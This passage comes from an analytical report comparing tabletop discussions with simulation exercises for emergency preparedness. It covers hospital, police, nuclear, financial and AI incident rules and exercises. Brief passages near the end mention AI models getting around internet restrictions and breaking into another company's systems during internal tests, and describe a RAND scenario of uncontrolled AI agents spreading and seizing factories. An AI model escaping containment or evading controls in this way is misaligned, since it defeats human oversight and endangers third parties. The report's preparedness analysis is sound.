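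The *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* is more enthusiastic, concluding that there is "no doubt" that such exercises are an excellent tool for improving disaster response. Its evidence does not justify that certainty. The reviewers narrowed 16,766 records to 29 papers and scored the quality of each out of ten. Twenty-four scored seven or more, which counts as good, but the scores measure how well researchers conducted a study, not how much the exercise helped. The reviewers also pooled tabletops, drills and full-scale exercises, so their conclusion gives no guidance on which to choose.

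A study from Taiwan, *Teaching mass casualty incident management to senior medical students* (Chou, Cheng and Lin, 2025), shows why results on learning tend to look so good. Groups of 7 to 11 students worked through a scenario about an explosion at a railway station by moving figurines around a model emergency department. They discussed 18 injects in about two hours. After each one, the facilitator explained the relevant principles and let the students revise their answer. The 326 students' average score on a ten-question test rose from 45% to 76%.

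That is a large gain, but the students answered the same questions before and after, and the study had no comparison group. Two hours of almost any good teaching on those topics might have raised their scores. The researchers also did not test what the students remembered months later. Only one of the 13 studies that Prashanth and colleagues reviewed tested participants again later, after one week.

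### The Emergo Train System is not a plain discussion

Some findings that writers credit to tabletops come from a more demanding format. Health services in the UK and elsewhere use the Emergo Train System, a kit for simulating mass-casualty incidents indoors. Whiteboards represent the incident site and hospital departments, and symbols represent casualties, staff and equipment. The kit has more than 800 casualty profiles, which list each person's injuries and treatment times. Exercise Socrates, the real-time exercise in Manchester in March 2017, used the kit.

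An Emergo exercise can look like a discussion because people gather around boards instead of treating patients. The table shows how the two differ and includes a full-scale exercise for comparison.

| | Scenario discussion | Emergo exercise | Full-scale exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties | The facilitator describes them | Symbols with injuries and treatment times | People acting as casualties |
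| Time | The facilitator can skip ahead | Real time | Real time |
| Surgery | Someone says the patient would go to theatre | Staff assign the patient to a theatre and a surgeon, who are then busy | Staff take the patient there |
| Two teams need the same surgeon | Someone has to think of it | The teams run into the problem | The teams run into the problem |
| Equipment is not where it should be | Nobody finds out | Nobody finds out | Staff may find out |

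An Emergo exercise is therefore a functional exercise. For almost a decade, until 2016, British hospitals could count one toward the official requirement for a live exercise.

Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues argue in *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS) for healthcare providers* (2024) that Emergo has much the same benefits as a live exercise. They distinguish four kinds of fidelity: environmental (the setting), physical (the tools and casualties), functional (the events and time pressure that make people act) and social (realistic interaction with others). Emergo has little environmental or physical fidelity, but they consider its functional and social fidelity similar to that of a live exercise.

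The argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Among 2,840 records, the reviewers found 36 relevant studies, six on Emergo-type exercises and 30 on live drills, functional exercises or full-scale exercises. They compared what the two groups of studies reported but did not rate the quality of any study. Nearly half of the 36 relied on observations or debriefs, and five did not explain how the exercise was evaluated. None of the Emergo exercises focused on decontamination, outbreak response or distributing stockpiles, so the comparison doesn't cover those tasks.

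Even if Emergo matches a live exercise, a plain discussion may not, because it lacks Emergo's clock and limited supply of surgeons. People often blur this distinction. Columbia University's summary of the review describes Emergo as "tabletop-style". Prashanth and colleagues also classify the study of Exercises Elsa and Socrates as a tabletop study. They give it 125 participants, but the study reports 86 survey responses.

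This classification affects the review's results, because the Manchester study is one of only two in the review that measured behaviour. The other followed 16 doctors after a postgraduate programme in disaster medicine and reported that some had become preparedness coordinators or started training as simulation instructors. Without the Manchester study, which is mostly about an Emergo exercise, the review contains no evidence of what tabletop participants did in a real emergency.

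### Direct comparisons

Few researchers have compared discussion with simulation in the obvious way, by randomly assigning people to one or the other and then giving them all the same test. Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) found no randomised trials among the 22 papers they reviewed in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*, although they had excluded student exercises and training courses, where such trials are easiest to run.

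Rashed, Cherukuri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Simulation versus Tabletop Exercises in Skill Development*, randomly assigned 64 emergency physicians to an hour of either tabletop or simulation training on mass-casualty incidents. The median knowledge score afterwards was 71% for the tabletop group and 57% for the simulation group. Comfort with managing such incidents rose by an average of 2.13 points after the tabletop and 1.68 after the simulation, a difference that was not statistically significant.

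There are two reasons for caution. First, the tabletop group ended with a median comfort rating of 5 out of 5 and the simulation group with 3, but their average gains differed by less than half a point, which suggests that the tabletop group was more comfortable from the start. It may also have known more. Second, the debriefs seem to have come after the tests, which would put simulation at a disadvantage because people may learn a good deal from discussing what they have just done under pressure.

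Still, a second randomised trial, of nursing trainees in India, had a similar result (Aluisio, Daniel and Grock, 2016, *Case-based Learning Outperformed Simulation Exercises in Disaster Preparedness Education Among Nursing Trainees*). Case-based learning, in which people work through written or spoken cases, is also a way of learning by talking, but it differs from a scenario discussion because it need not involve an organisation's own plan. Prashanth and colleagues also list a non-randomised comparison in which 45 senior paramedic students in Saudi Arabia took part in full-scale and tabletop exercises. The students learned a lot from both, and scored slightly higher after the tabletop.

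Not all the results favour discussion. *Training Nurses for Disasters* describes a 2022 study by Ghahremani and colleagues in which 40 nursing students prepared for a bioterrorist attack through either simulation or a traditional workshop. Both groups improved, but the simulation group retained more knowledge and had better practical skills.

These results may conflict less than they seem. People usually do best on tests that resemble their practice, so a test of practical skill favours those who have practised physically. A written test is closer to a discussion, and a facilitator can also explain more rules in an hour of discussion than people can pick up while treating an actor who plays a patient.

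Scores can also depend on the format of the test. *Comparison of Computerized Patients versus Live Moulaged Actors for a Mass-casualty Drill* (Claudius, Kaji and colleagues, 2015) compared how medical students sorted casualties by urgency with live actors and with cases on a computer, using the same rules for both. The students were faster and more accurate with the actors, although they found working with actors more stressful. Testing them only on the computer would have underestimated their ability.

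No good evidence shows that simulation is better than discussion for teaching people what a plan contains and who does what, and some evidence suggests it is worse. A full-scale exercise can also cost several times as much, so an organisation with that aim has little reason to pay for one. The trials don't show which group would respond better in a real emergency. Researchers could test this by putting both groups through the same unannounced drill a few months after the training.

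### Finding faults

The evidence for simulation is stronger when the aim is to find faults, though these comparisons are not quite fair either. The trauma centre that staged an exercise with 103 mock casualties discovered problems that earlier tabletops had missed. But the tabletops' findings were already known by then, so the simulation could only add to them. A discussion held after the simulation might also have found new problems.

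A fairer comparison would have two separate groups examine the same plan, one through discussion and the other through simulation. Suppose the discussion group finds 12 faults and the simulation group finds 15, with six in common. The discussion group has found 40% of the faults the simulation group found, and the simulation group has found 50% of those the discussion group found. Biologists use such overlap to estimate the size of animal populations. If both groups were equally likely to find any given fault, the plan would have about 12 × 15 / 6 = 30 faults. Together the groups have found 21, so about nine would remain.

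The two formats are good at finding different faults, so fewer faults are found by both and the estimated total number of faults is too high. But a small overlap would still be useful to know about, because it would mean that neither format could replace the other.

The published literature has too few accounts of discussion-based (tabletop) exercises to compare them with live ones. Of the 22 papers that Ledbury and colleagues reviewed, 19 described live exercises and only two described tabletops. A survey they cite found that tabletops are far more common than live exercises in practice. They suspect that journals prefer to publish large and ambitious exercises.

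The individual faults are more informative. Ledbury and colleagues warn that staff who only pretend to fetch the key to a cupboard may not know where it is in a real emergency, and they give the same warning about staff who only pretend to turn on the water for a decontamination tent. The warning applies to any simulation in which people skip a step, and to every discussion.

*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* describes 74 simulations that one hospital ran in its own wards and departments over two years, in which staff found 106 distinct safety threats. Of these, 21 involved equipment. Some staff did not know where the defibrillator was, and others could not find a step stool or quickly get a scalpel for an emergency caesarean. A discussion would probably have missed these faults.

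But the largest category in that hospital, with 41 threats, was resources and systems. It included unclear leadership and confusion about roles. A good facilitator could have found some of these problems without a simulation, for example by asking staff who leads the team.

Finding more faults helps only if someone corrects them. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* followed up 278 threats from simulation courses at 15 hospitals in New Zealand. After three months, staff had resolved 28%. They resolved threats involving equipment, room layout or specific tasks more often than those involving teamwork or the organisation. This modestly favours simulation, because the faults that only a simulation is likely to find may also be the ones staff are most likely to fix.

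A simulation can also lead to improvements that a discussion might have produced with less effort. In the Swiss study *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies*, four pharmacies carried out 69% of the expected actions in their first exercise and 84% in a second one at least four months later. Three of them wrote their first disaster action plan between the exercises. Both the practice and the plans may have helped, and an afternoon's discussion could also have persuaded a pharmacy to write a plan.

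### What responders said after the Manchester Arena bombing

On 22 May 2017, two months after Exercises Elsa and Socrates, a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena and left another 116 needing medical treatment. Some of the health workers who responded had discussed a mass-casualty plan in Elsa, some had practised it with Emergo in Socrates, and others had done both or neither.

Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to terrorist attacks in the UK that year, 79 of them in Manchester. They also interviewed 21 of the Manchester responders. In the survey, they asked people who had attended an exercise whether it had made a difference to their ability to respond.

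| Exercises attended | People | Said Elsa (discussion) made a difference | Said Socrates (Emergo) made a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa only | 5 | 2 | – |
| Socrates only | 20 | – | 19 |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| All who attended | 33 | 5 of 13 (38%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

Views on a discussion and a simulation rarely come from people who then faced a similar emergency, and the views in this survey clearly favour the simulation. But people were not assigned to the exercises at random. Elsa was mainly for commanders, while most people in the survey had hands-on roles, so it may have been less relevant to them. Socrates was also a week more recent. The fairest comparison is among the eight people who attended both exercises, where the gap between three and five could easily be due to chance.

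People who had attended an exercise also did not rate their own response significantly higher than their colleagues rated theirs (4.06 on average, against 3.94). The researchers compared the two groups on this and 17 other measures, including how clear people's roles were and how well the organisation had communicated. The only significant difference was that those who had attended an exercise felt better prepared by their training.

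One explanation is that the exercises increased confidence without improving performance. Another is that they improved everyone's performance, because staff who had taken part helped those who had not. One interviewee said that colleagues were glad somebody there knew what to do. If such help was common, comparing individuals would hide much of the benefit.

The interviews are more persuasive because people described particular decisions. One responder had learned in an exercise to leave space in the operating theatres for head injuries, and made different choices that night about who went to surgery. Staff had fixed problems with the blood supply in the weeks since the exercise. The plan already set how many patients each hospital would take, so ambulance controllers did not have to phone hospitals to ask. That plan was still being developed, and one interviewee said managers would not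 have used it without the confidence they had gained from Socrates.

A discussion could have taught someone to leave space for patients with head injuries. It is less likely to have given managers the confidence to use an unfinished plan. That confidence came from the Socrates exercise, where they had seen hospitals receive the casualties assigned to them in real time and cope.

Skryabina and colleagues relied on what participants said about themselves, so they overstate their results in calling them "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. Three of the five authors had worked in the emergency response department of Public Health England, which helped with the exercises, though none was on the delivery teams. The study does show that people can name specific things they did differently after a simulation, and that far fewer of them credited the discussion.

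### Exercise Winchester Accord

The police response to the same bombing shows that a realistic exercise achieves little if nobody acts on its findings. In May 2016, a year before the attack, Manchester's emergency services staged a mock terrorist attack on the Trafford Centre, a large shopping centre, in a live exercise called Winchester Accord. Much of the early response depended on one person, the force duty officer of Greater Manchester Police.

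In the exercise, the force duty officer had too much to do. According to Counter Terror Business' *Manchester terrorism training exercise 'quite a disaster'*, a fire station manager later testified that the fire and ambulance services had been expecting a call from either that officer or a firearms commander. The Independent's *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters were delayed by 90 minutes, while Sky News' *Manchester Arena inquiry* reports that firefighters and paramedics took more than two hours to arrive.

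Much the same happened on the night of the bombing. Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* reports from the public inquiry that by 22:57, 26 minutes after the explosion, the force duty officer was struggling with the number of roles he had and was hard to reach by phone. Firefighters did not reach the arena for more than two hours, and only one paramedic entered the scene of the explosion in the first 40 minutes. The officer told the inquiry he had not felt overwhelmed, but its chairman, Sir John Saunders, disagreed, saying the officer "simply had too much to do".

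*Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021) reports that the police inspectorate also raised the same risk with an assistant chief constable of Greater Manchester Police in November 2016, as part of a national review. The inquiry found that by 2017 the force was well aware of the problem and had not done enough about it, according to Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. The force has since admitted that it did not act on what it learned from earlier exercises.

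The lessons did not reach everyone who needed them either. Hello Rayo's *Something went wrong with emergency response to arena attack, inquiry told* reports that the commander who relieved the force duty officer at 00:15 told the inquiry he had not heard about the communication problems in the 2016 exercise or about the inspectorate's warning. He could not take over earlier because he couldn't get through by phone. The inquiry also found that some agencies had no system to ensure that their staff learned from exercises, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

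A scenario discussion might well have revealed the same fault. A facilitator could have asked the three services who would call the firefighters forward, who would command the armed officers and who would brief the other agencies. If they had named the same person each time, somebody might have asked how one person could do it all. The inspectorate did not need Winchester Accord to identify the risk. But a discussion could not have shown how long the firefighters would wait. A measured delay of 90 minutes or more ought to be harder to ignore than a remark that the duty officer may be busy, although in Manchester even the measured delay did not get the fault fixed.

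The hospitals and the police had both run simulations, so the format doesn't explain why a fault recurred in one case and not the other. The hospitals corrected several problems in two months, while the police left a serious one uncorrected for a year. Officials had also left problems uncorrected after Hurricane Pam and Exercise Cygnus.

### Why forecasts are so hard to check

Winchester Accord accurately forecast what went wrong a year later. But one accurate forecast isn't much evidence, especially since inquiries investigate emergencies that go badly. If an exercise goes badly and the next real response goes well, few people outside the organisation will hear about it.

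There is even less evidence about scenario discussions. The reviews describe no study that compared a team's score in a discussion with its later performance in a real emergency. Ledbury and colleagues consider the effect of exercises on real responses almost impossible to quantify because mass-casualty incidents are so unpredictable.

A calculation with invented figures shows how long it could take to test whether exercise scores are related to real performance. Suppose that 200 hospitals hold an exercise every year, and that each has a 2% chance per year of a mass-casualty incident. About four hospitals a year would then provide both an exercise score and a real response to compare it with. If the true correlation between the two were 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, researchers would need about 85 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Collecting them would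 take about 21 years.

Finding out whether simulation gives better forecasts than discussion would take far longer. If the correlation were 0.5 for simulations and 0.3 for discussions, researchers would need about 276 pairs for each format, which would take about 138 years at a total of four pairs a year.

Researchers would also need a common way to score the responses. Pek and colleagues could not combine the results of 20 full-scale exercises into a single measure because the evaluations differed too much. Real emergencies vary more than exercises do, and no observers with checklists are in place when they start.

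Exercise results are also hard to compare with real performance because a good organisation acts on them. If Greater Manchester Police had responded to the Winchester Accord exercise in 2016 by giving some of the force duty officer's tasks to others, the firefighters might have arrived promptly in 2017. The exercise would then have looked like a poor predictor, even though it had served its purpose. Exercise scores are therefore likely to predict real performance best in organisations that don't act on them.

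Instead of waiting for a real emergency, an organisation could compare a scenario discussion with an unannounced drill, provided it wrote down what people said and ran the drill before changing anything. The tuberculosis studies made a similar comparison between doctors' answers and their treatment of actors who posed as patients.

For example, the AI developer could ask 20 on-call engineers in a discussion how they would respond to a night-time alert, then send each of them the harmless test alert over the next two months. If 18 said they would stop the program within ten minutes and only 11 of those 18 did, the managers would have a first estimate of how far to trust what people tell them in a discussion.

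## Which rules accept a discussion as a test of readiness

Regulators have to decide which exercises count without waiting decades to find out whether exercises predict real performance, and their rules differ widely. Every other year, an American clinic can meet its obligation by discussing a scenario in a meeting. An American nuclear power station has to act out its response every two years while federal officials evaluate it. The EU requires its most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack on the systems their customers are using.

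| | US health care | US nuclear power | EU finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must exercise | Providers certified for Medicare or Medicaid | Every site with a power reactor, and the authorities in its emergency plan | Most financial firms; live attack tests only for those that authorities select |
| How often | Inpatient providers twice a year, outpatient providers once | Every two years, with drills in between | Yearly tests; a live attack test normally every three years |
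| Whether a discussion counts | For half of the exercises | Not as the two-yearly exercise | Possibly as one of the yearly tests, never as the live attack test |
| Who checks | Government surveyors, from records | Federal inspectors and evaluators | The financial authority |

### Health care

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) run the main US public health insurance programmes and set conditions for the providers they pay. CMS's *Guidance related to the Emergency Preparedness Testing Exercise Requirements* (2020) divides exercises into "required" exercises and "exercises of choice". A required exercise is a full-scale exercise with the local community or, if none is available, a functional exercise at the provider's own facility. An exercise of choice can also be a drill, tabletop or workshop. Hospitals, nursing homes and other inpatient providers do one of each every year.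 Outpatient providers, such as dialysis centres and home health agencies, alternate between the two.

CMS accepts a drill, a tabletop or a workshop as an exercise of choice. It defines a workshop as a planning meeting that sets the strategy for an exercise programme, so a provider can get credit for an exercise by holding a meeting to plan exercises. The reason CMS gives for using tabletops is that they can assess plans, policies and procedures "without deploying resources".

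A provider that activates its plan in a real emergency may skip its next full-scale or functional exercise, but must still complete its exercise of choice. This makes some sense, because a hospital that has just treated flood casualties has already carried out a response, and a discussion is a good way to review it. CMS suggested that providers use a tabletop to review how they handled Covid-19, including their supplies of protective equipment.

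But the exemption applies regardless of the kind of emergency, so a clinic that activated its plan for Covid-19 could skip an exercise that would have dealt with a fire or a power cut. The proof that surveyors look for can consist of alerts to staff, minutes of meetings or records of patient transfers, which mainly show that the provider used its plan rather than that the plan worked. Providers must separately analyse their response and keep a record of the analysis.

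The exemption can leave long gaps between full-scale exercises. In one of CMS's examples, an outpatient provider held a full-scale exercise in January 2019 and a tabletop in January 2020, then activated its emergency plan for Covid-19 that March. It could skip the full-scale exercise due in January 2021 and had to hold only an exercise of choice by January 2022, so its next full-scale exercise would come in January 2023, four years after the last. LeadingAge (2022), an association of providers of care for older people, reported that CMS announced another exemption in May 2022 for providers still using their Covid-19 plans or using them again. That could have extended the gap to six years.

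### Nuclear power

Appendix E to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations gives discussion a much smaller role. Each plant must exercise its emergency plan every two years, and state and local authorities must exercise theirs just as often. In a full-participation exercise, the authorities and the plant's staff "physically and actively take part", and mobilise enough people and equipment to verify that they could respond. The exercise must also test the timing of procedures, the emergency equipment and the communications networks. Staff may use a simulator of the site, so the exercise need not disturb a working reactor. These requirements come from the text that CustomsMobile, a website that reprints federal regulations, last checked in August 2026.

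The reason is that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must be able to conclude that adequate protective measures "can and will be taken" in an emergency. If the exercise doesn't support that conclusion, the plant must hold a remedial exercise. Plants must also correct any weakness they identify in their critiques of exercises, drills and training.

Even so, performed exercises had become less informative by the time the NRC (2011) tightened the rules. The NRC inspects the plants' part of each exercise and FEMA evaluates the authorities' part, and the plants had learned what both expected. Their scenarios "have become predictable", the NRC wrote. As a result, staff were practising for accidents unlike the ones they might face. In almost every scenario, they could not stop the accident before radiation escaped, the release began only after they had declared the highest level of emergency,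 and it ended before the exercise did.

Plants must now vary their scenarios over an eight-year cycle that includes an armed attack, an accident that escalates rapidly, and one that releases little or no radiation. The last tests whether staff can avoid overreacting. Plants must also send their scenarios to the NRC at least 60 days ahead. Discussion helped prepare this change, since the NRC had observed tabletops as well as live exercises while working out how an attack would differ from an accident.

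Despite regular exercises, nuclear plants sometimes declared real emergencies too late or not at all. The NRC found 13 such cases between 2000 and 2009, but it did not say how many emergencies plants declared on time, so the failure rate is unknown. The cases are consistent with the evidence on how surprise affects airline pilots.

Some weaknesses can also be found without an exercise. During a fire at one nuclear plant in 1991, staff on shift were so busy with firefighting and other duties that they failed to notify some key emergency personnel. Manchester's force duty officer had a similar problem in 2017. To prevent this at nuclear plants, the NRC proposed that each plant analyse in detail whether anyone on shift had conflicting emergency duties. That analysis can be done at a desk, and a good scenario discussion could contribute to it.

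### Finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation 2022/2554, has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, investment firms, exchanges and many other financial businesses. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. The regulation lists methods including vulnerability scans, source-code reviews, penetration tests and "scenario-based tests". It does not define the last of these, so a firm could plausibly count a tabletop as one. But firms must also test their continuity and recovery plans every year, and those tests must include scenarios in which the firm switches to its backup systems.

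National or EU authorities select some firms for a harder test, called threat-led penetration testing, based on their importance to the financial system and their technological risk. Testers study who might attack the firm and how, then use the same methods against its live systems. A few people at the firm know about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not. Under detailed rules from 2025, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards, the testers and defenders discuss what each side did.

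The test therefore covers detection as well as the response. The authority approves the test's scope, receives the main findings and the plan for fixing them, and certifies that the firm ran the test properly. A firm could fail to notice the attackers for 12 weeks and still be certified, because the certificate doesn't grade performance.

DORA's preamble explains that only firms whose technology and staff are mature enough for advanced tests should have to run them, while others use simpler methods. Advanced tests attack live systems and can cause a real outage. A small insurer that has never restored a backup would learn more, and more safely, by restoring one.

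### Why regulators loosen and tighten these rules

Regulators mostly talk about burden when they loosen exercise rules. Before 2019, every provider under the Medicare and Medicaid rules had to run two tests a year, according to ShakeOut's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About CMS Emergency Preparedness Regulation*. CMS then cut the requirement to one for outpatient providers, in a rule with "Burden Reduction" in its title.

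Under the lighter rule, emergency preparedness still takes providers other than nursing homes and similar facilities a total of about 1.25 million hours a year, according to Class Weekly's *Information Collection Request*, which reproduces a CMS filing. PolicyRisk puts the number of providers at 180,915, which works out to about seven hours each. Those hours have to cover plans, policies and training as well as exercises, so the estimate probably leaves out most of the time staff spend taking part in exercises.

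The Virginia Electric Power Company made a similar argument in 1992, when it asked the NRC to let nuclear plants exercise their own plans every two years instead of every year (NRC, 1996). In the NRC's summary of the petition, the company called the yearly exercise "resource intensive but of marginal importance to safety". The regulations now set a two-year interval, but plants must hold drills in between, including at least one that combines several main parts of the response. Instructors may help during these drills, so the drills serve more for training than for evaluation.

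The NRC gave a different kind of reason in 2011, when it tightened the rules to make practice for armed attacks compulsory. All the plants had already agreed to this practice, and the NRC accepted that a voluntary programme might work. But without a requirement, it could not ensure that the changes would be permanent and consistent across all sites.

During the pandemic, American health providers that had activated their emergency plans were automatically exempt from the next performed exercise. Nuclear plants had to apply individually for a temporary exemption and meet set conditions, according to the NRC's *Emergency Preparedness and Response*.

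Both agencies are now loosening their rules more widely. In July 2026, the NRC (2026) proposed to allow performance-based emergency planning, which sets outcomes instead of prescribing methods, for every type of reactor. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the wider package "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the package would also allow more flexibility in the exercises that plants hold before they start operating. It adds that Nieh expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026).

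A separate NRC staff proposal is more worrying. ANS's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* describes a plan to combine mock attacks on plants into one inspection every three years, with the option of giving plants a larger role in writing the scenarios. The staff argue that a single inspection would cut costs while keeping the sample size consistent. But in 2011 the NRC found that the scenarios plants had designed with state and local agencies were predictable, and a larger role for plants could bring that problem back.

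Hospice News' *CMS Proposes New CARE Rule to Reduce Regulations* (2026) reports that CMS proposed its own package of cuts to regulations on 5 November 2026, with comments open until 5 January 2027. The changes listed in National Law Review's *CMS Wants to End Certain COVID Requirements* (2026) include an end to some staff training on readiness for emergency services, but none concerns the number or type of emergency exercises.

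### The trade-off

Burden is a legitimate concern, because a demanding rule may lead to fewer or worse exercises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule covers 100 clinics. If it requires a functional exercise, 30 clinics run a proper one and find ten faults each, while the other 70 do something perfunctory and find none. If it accepts a tabletop, 90 clinics hold a serious discussion and find four faults each. The clinics then find 360 faults in total, compared with 300 under the stricter rule.

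On these numbers, the lighter rule does more good across the sector. But it gives the regulator much weaker evidence about any particular clinic, and none of the 360 faults is likely to be a broken pager or a generator that won't start. The lighter rule therefore suits a regulator who wants many organisations to improve a little, but not one who has to know whether a particular site could cope.

This partly explains why the rules differ. CMS oversees more than 180,000 providers, and most of their failures would harm a limited number of people. The NRC oversees far fewer sites, any one of which could endanger a region. DORA requires cheap tests for most firms and an expensive one for those whose failure would spread to others.

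The companies that train the most advanced AI models are few, well funded and technically capable, and a serious failure at one of them could do harm far outside the company. They are much more like nuclear plants and major banks than clinics, so the best argument for accepting a tabletop hardly applies to them, which is that it gets more organisations to exercise.

### What AI rules require

So far, AI rules have mostly required developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and allow some outside checks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these rules, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the duties to use outside evaluators and auditors. The fourth measure in the table, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is a set of commitments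 that AI companies signed with President Trump.

| Measure | Main duties | Operative words | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Safety framework, incident reports, outside evaluation of models | "independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations" | Published July 2025; voluntary, but a way to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act |
| California SB 53 | Published framework, incident reports | "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents" | In force since 1 January 2026 |
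| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework, yearly outside audit | "perform an independent audit of compliance" | Passed in 2026; Charnock and colleagues count it among regulatory requirements |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams, outside auditors, minimum standards for internal controls | Standards not yet due | Voluntary; signed 29 September 2026 |

None of the duties in the table requires staff to practise a response, even by discussing it. SB 53 comes closest to requiring a response plan, since a large developer's framework must describe how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, but a company could describe a response that nobody has tried. The EU Code's outside evaluators test models. Their tests can show that a model is able to break out of a test environment, but not whether the engineer on duty at night could stop it.

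Deadlines for reporting incidents put some time pressure on the response. Under the Code, developers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. SB 53 allows 24 hours if there is an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", and New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, allows 72 hours for safety incidents. A developer that has never rehearsed may struggle to collect the facts in time.

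Under SB 53 and the Code, however, the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident or the model's part in it, so reporting deadlines do little to test detection. In the invented Saturday-night example, the hours before the first alert would not have made the developer's report late.

The Illinois audit could cover more, depending on what the developer has promised. If a company's framework commits it to a shutdown drill every three months, an auditor could ask for the dates and times of the drills, and a missing drill would be a breach. If another company's framework doesn't mention drills, the auditor has no drill commitment to check. Auditing compliance can make a good promise credible, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Auditors or embedded assessors could also watch an exercise if someone holds one.

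A serious argument for this emphasis on frameworks is that preventing an irreversible catastrophe is worth more than practising the response to it. Zhang and colleagues compare emergency preparedness for AI to fire safety, and say that they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. But developers still need to test their response even when prevention is good, and they have already had incidents to respond to. Charnock and colleagues describe one in which OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal tests and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

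China has gone further in writing guidance on the response itself. According to Zhang and colleagues, a national standards committee issued emergency-response guidelines for generative AI services in September 2025, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Under the guidelines, providers should prepare before an emergency, monitor for signs of one, act quickly and assess their own response afterwards. Zhang and colleagues still consider China's emergency preparedness underdeveloped.

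In the United States, the details of the Accord are still undecided. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to hire their auditors up to a month before the standards exist.

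The wording of those standards will determine what auditors can find out. If a standard requires a company to "maintain an incident response plan", an auditor can confirm that by reading a document. If it requires the company to "exercise" the plan, a tabletop will probably satisfy it, as it does for a clinic. For auditors to learn whether staff can respond, the standard would have to require a demonstration, such as an on-call engineer stopping a harmless job within ten minutes, at night and without warning, timed by the auditor.

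## What AI incident exercises have tested so far

The AI rules described above don't require developers to rehearse incidents, so most AI exercises so far have been voluntary. The best documented are tabletop discussions involving government officials. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held two in 2024, both with technology companies. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, later held others in the United States and Europe. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four American runs of one scenario. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) summarises sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

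| | CISA, first | CISA, second | RAND, United States | RAND, Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When | 13 June 2024; four hours | Later in 2024 | Four two-hour runs over two months from spring 2025 | Three sessions; findings published July 2026 |
| People in the room | Over 50 experts from government and technology companies | AI companies and infrastructure operators that use AI | 11 to 14 officials and analysts per run | 15 to 20 senior officials per session |
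| Scenario | Cyber incident involving a system that uses AI | Cyber incident involving a system that uses AI | Cyberattack that turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents | Criminals use a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks |
| Decisions asked for | What to share, and with whom | How to work together under a draft playbook | How to respond without knowing the attacker, then how to fight the agents | How a cabinet should handle the crisis |
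| Main finding | Whom to contact | Lessons for the final playbook | The best response depends on who is attacking | Officials lacked agreed thresholds and independent information |
| Anything carried out | No | No | No | No |

### CISA's exercises and the playbook

The first exercise took place at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA's list of participants includes OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon Web Services, the FBI and the National Security Agency. Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list, although CISA says other technology firms attended.

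CISA did not disclose the imaginary incident used in the exercise, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). A participating company described it as the compromise of a critical AI system. In such a scenario the AI system is the target, so the exercise wouldn't show how a developer responds when its own model carries out the attack.

Clayton Romans, an official in CISA's partnership with industry, told Axios that the exercise helped the agency work out whom to contact at companies during an AI incident, and companies work out whom to contact in government. This is modest but useful, though contact lists go out of date as people change jobs, and finding out who answers at night would require test calls.

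In the second exercise, AI companies and infrastructure operators tried out a draft playbook for working together on AI security incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists four objectives for the two exercises, including examining how companies respond to an incident with several stages, but it reports no results. CISA had promised the playbook by the end of 2024 and published it in January 2025 as a guide to voluntary information sharing.

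Discussing a draft could show, for example, that companies' lawyers would object to sending the government certain logs within a day, but not whether a company still had those logs or could extract them in time.

### RAND's American runs

In RAND's American exercises, participants played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security advisor. In the first half, the participants learned that a cyberattack by an unknown attacker had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

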